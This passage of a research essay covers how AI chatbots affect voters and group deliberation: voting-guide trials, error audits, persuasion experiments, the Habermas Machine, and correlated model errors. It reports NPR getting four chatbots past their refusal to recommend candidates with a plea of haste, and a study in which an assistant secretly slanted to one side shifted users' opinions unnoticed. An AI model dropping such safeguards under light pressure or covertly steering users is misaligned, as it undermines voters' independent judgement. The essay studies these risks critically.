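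The chatbot may also have made people more curious. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions that mattered to their own decision, and those with BallotBot later spent 80 percent longer looking for the answers. That was an extra 20 seconds, about the time it takes to read one chatbot reply, and they were no more likely to find an answer. A better sign of curiosity is that 12 percent of them clicked through to another proposition, compared with 7 percent of those with the guide. After the survey, however, the BallotBot group returned to their source no more often than the guide group.

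BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. Of the participants with the guide, 85 percent said they had voted on their proposition. The share was 0.7 points lower among those with BallotBot, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. More than a third of the original participants did not answer this final survey.

### Voter guides that compare candidates

Two other trials came closer to testing how people choose between candidates or parties. In the first, researchers built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. The comparison group used whatever sources they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people with the AI guide were more inclined to vote, felt less hostile towards the other party, and chose candidates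 who better matched their policy preferences.

The last result is the most relevant here because choosing a candidate who shares your views is much of what a voter has to do. But people made this choice after using the guide, so the result doesn't show how well they would choose without one. The summary reports no test of knowledge, with or without the guide, and its turnout finding is about whether people intended to vote, not whether they did.

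The second trial concerned voting advice applications, websites on which people answer a questionnaire and find out which parties agree with them. Voters have used these for years, so they were already relying on software to match their views to a party before they turned to chatbots. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues built a conversational version that drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

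In three experiments, nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation talked to the chatbot about the issues they cared about. Macdonald (2026) reports that their knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on those issues and about 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also reports weaker effects on votes than on knowledge. Macdonald doesn't say how soon the knowledge test followed the conversation or whether participants could still use the chatbot, so the gains can't be taken as evidence of what they knew without its help.

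A similar German study, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), relied on people's own impressions. Participants largely agreed that a chatbot had helped them understand the political landscape, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who used chatbots every day were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as those who rarely or never did. The daily users may have learned more, or they may think better of chatbots.

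The trials covered requests for facts and, to some extent, for comparisons. None tested what happens when people ask a chatbot to choose for them, although 40 percent of the chatbot users Pew surveyed wanted suggestions of that kind.

### How often the answers are wrong

The chatbots in these trials mostly drew on documents the researchers had picked, whereas ordinary chatbots rely on their training and on whatever they find online. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six widely used models with questions about elections in ten American states. It collected 2,400 answers in June 2026, half in English and half in Spanish.

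Most questions were about voting procedures, such as registration and identification. Of the English answers, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent left out something a voter needed, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, at 89 percent, and Meta's model had the lowest, at 61 percent. In Spanish, the average share across all models was 55 percent.

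If errors occur independently, a voter who asks three such questions in English has about a one in three chance of getting at least one outdated or wrong answer. This estimate is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer versions.

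Other audits found error rates from 5 to almost 40 percent. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results of an October test of seven services by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. AFP covers a test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* describes Demos's test during the Scottish election of 2026. The organisations counted different things, as the table shows.

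| Who tested the chatbots | What they counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | A clear factual error, on any election question | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate information on how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or wrong information on how to vote, in English | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same, plus incomplete answers | 29% |
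| Demos | Factual errors | 34.1% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

If auditors count any error as a failure, a long answer with one wrong detail fails, so the highest error rates don't mean that a third of voters would come away with a false picture. Error rates also depend heavily on the product. Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that the researchers had collected some answers through a developer interface, where key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared both ways of collecting answers and found similar results.

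Mistakes about procedure can prevent people from casting a valid vote, however good their judgement is. In an example that NPR saw, Claude told a Michigan voter that the registration deadlines were later than they really were. Voters can avoid such errors by checking the state's official website, but the States United Democracy Center (2026), which examined nearly 1,000 AI answers, found that AI services directed people there less than half the time.

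Chatbots are much better at correcting false claims. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested endorsed false or misleading claims in the test questions at most 4 percent of the time. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, between February and August 2026. Chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, though most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors* adds that the chatbots kept rejecting the theories when users pressed them. That is reassuring, because 71 percent of the chatbot users in Pew's survey were checking something they had heard elsewhere.

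Few of these audits measure how often voters would have been misled without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is an exception. Journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left fewer of them unchallenged than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the results below them, and far more people see those summaries than consult a chatbot about politics. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of Americans said they read the summaries.

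### Asking whom to vote for

Advice on how to vote is the hardest kind of chatbot answer to check, because no official source lists the right choices. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Mia Taylor wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from finishing in the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that Claude recommended Karen Bass over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Bass and Raman both advanced. Whether the advice was good depends on forecasts of how other people would vote, and on how Taylor would have ranked Bass and Raman if Pratt had not been running.

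Companies train chatbots not to recommend candidates, but users can easily get around this. NPR posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one independent and one conservative, and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first. When the journalists said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI named candidates who fitted the voters' stated views, but Gemini did not.

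Matching a voter to a candidate is fairly easy in a race between two parties with well-known positions, and the voters in NPR's test had already said what they cared about. Matching is harder with many parties. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters, each with the views of one party on Hungary's 2026 ballot, and repeatedly asked chatbots for advice as those voters. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90 percent of the tests with a detailed profile of a Tisza supporter. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate bias, and Tisza's rise after 2024 may have come too late to be covered in the models' training data.

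A Dutch regulator found a similar problem in 2025, when four chatbots steered people towards two of 15 parties in 56 percent of conversations. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, the regulator found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, as Erikson notes. People who use chatbots because they know little about local politics are therefore likely to get the worst advice.

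### When a chatbot argues for one side

Campaigns can also use chatbots to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study published that year in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, chatbots moved people by about 10 points.

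In the second study, published in *Science*, nearly 77,000 people discussed more than 700 political topics with 19 language models. The chatbots changed opinions most when they filled their replies with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Storytelling and appeals to anger worked less well. Felix Simon of the University of Oxford points out in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, and that 30 percent of the statements were false in the most extreme configuration. However, PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that the less accurate chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive.

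These effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers paid people to take part, while a voter at home can close the chat. Simon adds that a changed preference doesn't automatically lead to a different vote. Christian Hoffmann, who studies political communication at the University of Leipzig, doubts that shifts of this size mean participants really changed their minds.

A campaign can also influence voters without its own chatbot, by publishing pages that ordinary chatbots are likely to repeat. Digital Trends reports that Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, put a structured list of questions and answers on his website after finding that chatbots barely reflected his priorities. The chatbots' answers soon began to connect his background with his policies. Lloyd only made his own views easier to find, but an opponent could use the same method to spread attacks on him.

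A chatbot can change a person's view without weakening their ability to form one. Someone who hears reasons and changes her mind is doing what deliberation requires, and if the reasons are true and relevant, she is better prepared to vote. If they are false or one-sided, she may choose badly even though she reasoned well. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, notes in InsideHook's *What Effect Can AI Chatbots Have on Voters?* that even accurate claims can mislead by omission.

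Suppose a chatbot turns a tenant against a candidate by falsely telling her that he opposed a limit on rent increases. If she can still compare candidates, a friend can correct the error by showing her the council's voting record. The record would be of little use to her if she had lost that ability. The persuasion experiments concern only the first case, in which a voter is misinformed but can still compare candidates.

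The two problems could still make each other worse. People who are out of practice at checking claims may be easier to persuade, although these experiments were not designed to test that. But even a well-practised voter would struggle to check dozens of claims from a six-minute conversation.

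## What happens to a group's discussion when AI drafts or mediates it?

In the best-known experiments, groups that used an AI mediator agreed slightly more afterwards than before, and their members preferred its statements to those that other participants wrote. But the members never talked to one another, and the researchers didn't test whether the groups had become better or worse at reaching agreement on their own. Some other tools only translate what people say, so the effect on a group depends largely on which part of the work the software takes over.

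### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built mostly at Google DeepMind. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions. Small groups, usually of five, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

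1. Each member privately writes an opinion, with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model turns these opinions into many candidate group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' preferences, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and picks the winners.
5. The members rank several of the winning statements, and a count of these real votes selects one.
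6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The software writes revised statements that take the critiques into account. The members vote again, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The simulated vote in step 4 favours compromises. Suppose five residents are discussing a bus lane, and the candidates propose a full-time lane, a rush-hour lane and no lane. The second model predicts that two residents would rank the candidates in that order, two would rank them in reverse, and one would put the rush-hour lane first. If the software counted only first choices, the rush-hour lane would come last. The rush-hour lane wins under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by Tessler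 and others, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement.

### What changed in the groups

Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as a human mediator, who received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Since the human mediators were amateurs, the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional.

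A further 1,692 people in 349 groups went through the full procedure, and they preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. To check whether they simply valued a statement they had worked on, the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes ignored the critiques. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had used the critiques, so the members' input did improve the result.

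The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one extra person switching to the majority in every five discussions. Members reported that their view hadn't changed in 60 percent of the discussions.

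Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't rise. Tessler and colleagues present this as a comparison with people who exchange views directly, but these people couldn't reply to one another either. The experiment shows that a shared statement brought people closer together than separate opinions did, but not how the machine compares with a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from having any mediator draft a shared text.

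Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the initial statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Agreement rose again. On five of nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't move. They found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts, though groups that all rely on one model may still come to think alike (see the next section). The assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs could agree on a false statement.

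That assembly was the team's own replication. Later papers on AI and deliberation, including *Agora*, cite the 2024 results as evidence of what an AI mediator can do, without repeating the experiment. Organisers of real assemblies in Luxembourg and Japan have since used AI for more modest tasks, described below.

### What the members still do

In these groups, people write an opinion, object to a draft and vote. They give reasons and may change their minds, but they read a summary instead of talking to each other. Jurors have to talk to each other, and any lasting benefit of jury service may depend on that, so we can't assume that the Habermas Machine would have the same effect.

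Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. In a follow-up essay, they add that a group may struggle to carry out an agreed policy if its members don't trust one another. But privacy also means that nobody has to fear the group's disapproval and a confident speaker can't dominate the discussion.

Critics think AI mediation removes the most valuable part of a discussion. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind one another's positions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Volpe thinks a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Tessler and colleagues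 reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion even if it doesn't match their own view.

*Habermolt* (2026), by contrast, treats the remaining human work as the obstacle. It argues that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would remove that limit but leave people with almost no practice in deliberating.

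### Tools that build a skill and tools that replace it

DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has proposed sorting these tools by a distinction borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability when they lose the tool, as people who trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic. It is competitive if the ability declines. This is the same as the unassisted test, and it roughly matches the difference between scaffolding and substitution. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* applies the distinction to seven skills.

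| Skill | What it involves | AI use that may build it | AI use that may replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values and beliefs | Questions that help people set out their views before a meeting | A chatbot that infers their position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expert claims | Turning a dense briefing into audio or video | Weighing the competing arguments for them |
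| Dialogue | Listening, responding and giving reasons | Live translation | Writing a participant's contribution |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Pointing out an objection the group has passed over | Softening harsh words before others read them |
| Collaboration | Moving from separate opinions to a shared judgement | A draft summary for the group to revise | A finished summary of what the group said |
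| Imagination | Picturing alternatives in enough detail to discuss them | Finding precedents elsewhere | Asking a model what the future could look like |
| Facilitation | Guiding a discussion so that everyone can contribute | Private tips for a novice facilitator | A moderator that decides who speaks |

Most entries in the last two columns are hypotheses. Chwalisz and colleagues say that many of the tools haven't been tested for these effects, so they had to infer the likely direction of each tool's effect. Even the evidence that ordinary assemblies build these skills is indirect. The studies Chwalisz and colleagues cite found more tolerance, trust and political engagement among participants, but these are mostly attitudes and habits, and someone can become more tolerant without getting better at giving reasons. Tessler and colleagues describe research on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with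 later political participation rising in some cases and falling in others.

### Summarising

Organisers can have a language model summarise the transcripts of a discussion, then present the summary to the group as what the group said. Facilitators told DemocracyNext that the group loses energy when this happens, and one called the sorting of ideas into themes "the heart of the process". These are the impressions of people whose work the software would replace, although they have watched many groups.

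A citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used AI to summarise its discussions. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. This gave the group a common starting point to revise. The account comes from a paper co-written by the person who runs Dembrane, the company that made the tool, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

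The example also shows a limit of Krakauer's test. If the organisers removed the translation, many members could no longer follow the discussion, but nobody would have lost a skill. By the strict definition, the tool is neither complementary nor competitive. Its main value may be that it gives people who couldn't otherwise have talked a chance to practise.

Somebody has to summarise what large groups write, because reading 65 words from each of 1,000 residents would take more than four hours at 250 words a minute. Whether software, officials or consultants write the summary, the residents don't, so its accuracy matters more at that scale. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions.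 The problem isn't inevitable, since the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, but Tessler and colleagues tested that system in groups of up to five.

Their follow-up essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The software would look for common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. The essay also warns that a system optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements.

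### Facilitating

Stanford University's online deliberation platform gives each member of a small group the same speaking time and stops them when it runs out. Enríquez and colleagues list automated turn-taking among the safeguards that let less assertive people speak, but DemocracyNext sees it as a failure to understand conversation. Some people need longer to make a point, two people may need a quick exchange to clear something up, and a quiet member may prefer to listen until the end. DemocracyNext also asks how software would handle someone who bursts into tears, which facilitators say happens fairly often.

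According to the essay by Tessler and others, Gelauff and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated discussions with Stanford's automated facilitator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether members considered opposing arguments. This suggests that people can find such discussions satisfying, but the ratings don't show whether they learned to run a discussion themselves.

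DemocracyNext's main objection to AI facilitation is that a democracy needs more citizens who can facilitate, and automation would leave fewer. The objection is strongest for groups that run their own meetings. In a professionally run assembly, most members never facilitate, so they would lose little practice if AI replaced the professional. DemocracyNext concedes that a human facilitator who does everything also doesn't make the group any better at guiding itself. In a tenants' association where members take turns in the chair, an AI chair would remove the practice altogether. The same software could instead send private tips to whoever is chairing, such as a note that two people haven't spoken. A novice might manage without the tips after a few meetings, which would be easy to test.

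### Drafting and rewording

AI can also write a participant's contribution for them. Chwalisz and colleagues object to tools that turn someone's rough thoughts into a polished argument to present as their own, because the person hasn't worked out the reasons themselves. They prefer tools that prompt the person to name the experience or value behind their view. The objection is persuasive for people who could have written the argument themselves, but weaker for those who would otherwise have stayed silent, like the resident who needed help with a letter to a councillor.

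Rewording is a milder form of help. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest rephrasings to people in partisan conversations. Enríquez and colleagues report that the suggestions improved mutual understanding and democratic reciprocity (roughly, willingness to give opponents a fair hearing) without shifting people's policy views. The lack of a shift matters because a tool that made conversations kinder by changing people's beliefs would be a form of persuasion.

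DemocracyNext criticises a similar-sounding tool, an "F-bomb translator" that softens harsh messages before the recipient sees them, because people then never learn to tolerate conflict. A person who receives a suggestion, however, can compare it with their own sentence and reject it, and might learn from the comparison. The translator gives the sender no such chance, and the recipient responds to words the sender didn't choose. Enríquez and colleagues' account of the Argyle experiment doesn't say whether participants wrote more considerately once the suggestions stopped.

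Other tools ask people questions instead of writing their arguments for them. In a working paper by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people to set out the arguments for their own position and added none of its own. Extreme views became less common, apparently because people took other perspectives more seriously, not because their arguments improved. Plural Reality's Cartographer does something similar in assemblies in Japan, where members use it after hearing an expert and before talking in small groups. One of its developers, Shutaro Aoyama, admits that the order of questions and the wording of summaries can still shape what people think. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that the software makes people's views coherent for them and presents the result as their own expression.

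### The case for scale

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help many more people deliberate. Citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. Public hearings favour those with time and confidence, and online forums often turn hostile. The choice has been between serious discussion for a few people and superficial participation for many. AI could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions at very little cost per extra participant.

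Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide. At 50 to 200 members each, roughly 50,000 to 200,000 people have ever sat in one. Without AI's help, almost everyone else would have no organised discussion of a policy at all. Even if an AI-assisted session gave people only a tenth of the practice that an assembly does, a country could build more civic skill overall by offering it to a hundred times as many people, provided that small amounts of practice add up. They may not, since half an hour of typing could teach nothing that lasts.

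Enríquez and colleagues don't want AI to decide anything. They ask for four safeguards against over-reliance: people should approve whatever the AI writes, see several options instead of one recommendation, be free not to use the AI, and meet some friction before reaching an AI-generated conclusion. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes a statement of agreement, and warn that the second risks replacing human deliberation.

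The Habermas Machine fails that standard, even though the paper also cites it as an example of AI finding common ground. It does better on the other safeguards. Its users choose among several statements, write critiques before the final version, and can reject the result. But they can't opt out of the AI, because the procedure produces no group statement without it. DemocracyNext and the supporters of scale both want AI to support people's reasoning, and they disagree mostly about how much human contact a group can give up in exchange for more members.

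### Would people take part?

Using AI to scale up deliberation helps only if people are willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberative event, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or encouraging balanced participation. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to people. Respondents were less interested in taking part when a task was assigned to AI, and they expected the discussion to be worse.

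The survey measured only interest in an imaginary event, and people may become less reluctant with experience. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements, and the participants still rated them highly. But these participants had already agreed to take part, so their reaction is weak evidence about people who would refuse.

Who stays away may matter more than how many people do. In the German survey, AI put people off more if they saw more risks in it and less if they saw more benefits. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, which doesn't follow the familiar gaps in education or social background. An assembly that balanced its members by age, income and region could still end up short of people who distrust AI. An assembly on AI regulation would then be missing many of the people with the strongest objections. Organisers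 could check for this by asking everyone they invite, including those who decline, about their attitude to AI.

### Testing the skill itself

The study of Agora, the tool for practising consensus-finding, came closest to measuring deliberative skill. Its developers interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic workers first. They then asked 44 students to write policies on both topics that as many interviewees as possible would support. A language model predicted each interviewee's support and updated the prediction whenever a student revised the policy. A randomly chosen group of students could also click on an interviewee to hear their reasons in their own voice, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

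Students who heard the reasons rated their understanding of other people higher (5.60 versus 4.72), and their policies acknowledged opposing views more often. Other differences, such as how well they justified their policies, were not statistically significant. Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, 70 to 75 percent. One student who saw only the numbers described "trying to convolute the statement" to raise its predicted support. People can evidently also write the bland statements that are a concern in Tessler's essay if a predicted approval score is their only guide.

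The students wrote all these policies with the tool, in a single session of 30 to 45 minutes. Neither this study nor the Habermas Machine experiments show whether participants could find common ground in person afterwards, without AI. Tessler and colleagues could have added a fourth question for their groups to settle without the machine, and compared the results with those of groups that had talked unaided from the start.

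A good test would need more sessions than that. Researchers could assign some groups to an AI mediator, some to a human facilitator and some to neither, have them meet monthly for a year, and then have every group discuss an unfamiliar local problem without help. They could score the discussions with the existing Discourse Quality Index, which Agora's developers adapted for written policies. It rates how fully speakers justify their claims and whether they engage with opposing positions. The groups with neither are essential because people who meet twelve times may get better at discussion even without a mediator or facilitator.

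## Does a group judge worse when its members rely on the same system?

A group can judge worse when its members rely on the same system, even if the system makes each member a better judge. People who copy one source also copy its mistakes, so a vote no longer cancels them out. The mathematics is simple, but there is little evidence that this has happened in real electorates, because researchers have mostly studied opinions, stories and computer code, and seldom group decisions.

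### How copying can make a majority worse

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members. His theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then larger groups are more likely to choose correctly, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

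Suppose 101 residents vote independently on whether a bus lane would shorten the average journey, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Then suppose some residents copy an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, while the others still judge for themselves.

| Residents who copy the adviser | Average resident is right | Majority is right |
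|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| All 101 | 80% | 80% |

With 20 copiers, the majority is almost certain to be right whenever the adviser is. When the adviser is wrong, all 20 copiers are too, and the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 81 residents are. The chance of that is about a third, so the majority is right in 80 percent of cases plus a third of the remaining 20 percent, or about 87 percent.

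Each resident judges better by copying the system, so each has a good reason to do it. The group can still do worse, even if nobody is lazy or loses a skill.

This result depends on the size of the group and on how often the residents and the adviser are right. A committee of five such residents would be right only 68 percent of the time on its own, so it would do better to copy the adviser. Independent residents need a group of about 17 to match an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. Even all 101 would do better to copy the adviser if it were right more than 98 percent of the time. If each resident were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of all 101 would be right only 2 percent of the time.

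### How independent were voters before?

Real voters don't meet Condorcet's conditions. Some questions on a ballot have no correct answer, or people disagree about what would make an answer correct. For example, they might disagree about whether an election should choose the candidate who would serve the public best or the one the public prefers. Voters also differ in how much they know.

The assumption that members judge independently is the least realistic. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another at the polling station, but they have already seen the same news and heard the same rumours. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) makes this point about people in general, who watch the same news, browse the same websites and share the same biases.

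The best reply to the worry about chatbots is that voters already share sources of error, such as the news. Suppose that in 15 percent of votes the news misleads everyone, so that each resident is right only 40 percent of the time. In the other votes each is right 63.5 percent of the time, which keeps the average at 60 percent. A majority of 101 is then right about 85 percent of the time, and adding a million voters would hardly help, because most of them would still be wrong when the news was misleading. If all of them copy the adviser, the majority's accuracy falls to 80 percent from 85, rather than from the 98 percent it would reach if voters made their mistakes independently.

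People also make the same mistakes as one another without AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares how often people are wrong together with how often independent judges of the same accuracy would be. Three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent judges would be. The ratio was 2.7 both for people judging emotions in video clips and for forecasters of world events. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, but the difference suggests that sharing a source of information matters more than sharing a method.

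AI advice can even make people's errors less alike. In the cancer diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. Simulated committees of these people reached 70.5 percent by majority vote, but would have reached 75.6 percent if their errors had been independent. People who had AI help during the diagnosis were more accurate, shared fewer errors and gained more from voting. Accurate advice can apparently correct mistakes that many people would otherwise share.

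Independence still seems worth protecting. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used 10 existing datasets to compare two ways of combining people and AI. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who had not seen the advice settled any disagreement. The second method was more accurate in every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But it did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person sided with the AI's mistake about half the time. The researchers simulated these groups from recorded answers rather than observing people working this way.

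### Would a second chatbot help?

Much of the problem would disappear if people used different chatbots with unrelated faults. If the 20 copiers in the first example were split evenly between two independent advisers, each right 80 percent of the time, the majority would be right 96 percent of the time instead of 87.

However, chatbots from different companies do not make independent errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while for pairs of human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the two advisers' mistakes were that strongly correlated, the majority would be right about 89 percent of the time, so the second adviser would add only about two percentage points.

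The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided that difficulty by using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random picking. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another. Random picking sets a low baseline, however, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The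 Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about hard questions, which make models look dependent because most of them fail.

People who consult several chatbots may read too much into their agreement. Three independent advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time are right 98 percent of the time when they all agree, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). If the advisers always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80 percent of the time when they agree, the same as one adviser alone, and the user can't tell which case applies.

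Disagreement can mislead too. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two will disagree with it about 61 percent of the time. Someone who sees this disagreement may wrongly conclude that the advisers don't know the answer.

### Do people's opinions converge?

This matters only if people adopt what the system tells them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

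People who wrote with the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Convenience doesn't fully explain the effect on people's posts, because participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who took four to six minutes. Most people didn't notice the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

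The survey came in the same session, so the shift may have faded within days. Also, few people hold fixed views on the topic. Later work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues used more contested issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026), attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position in two experiments with 2,582 people.

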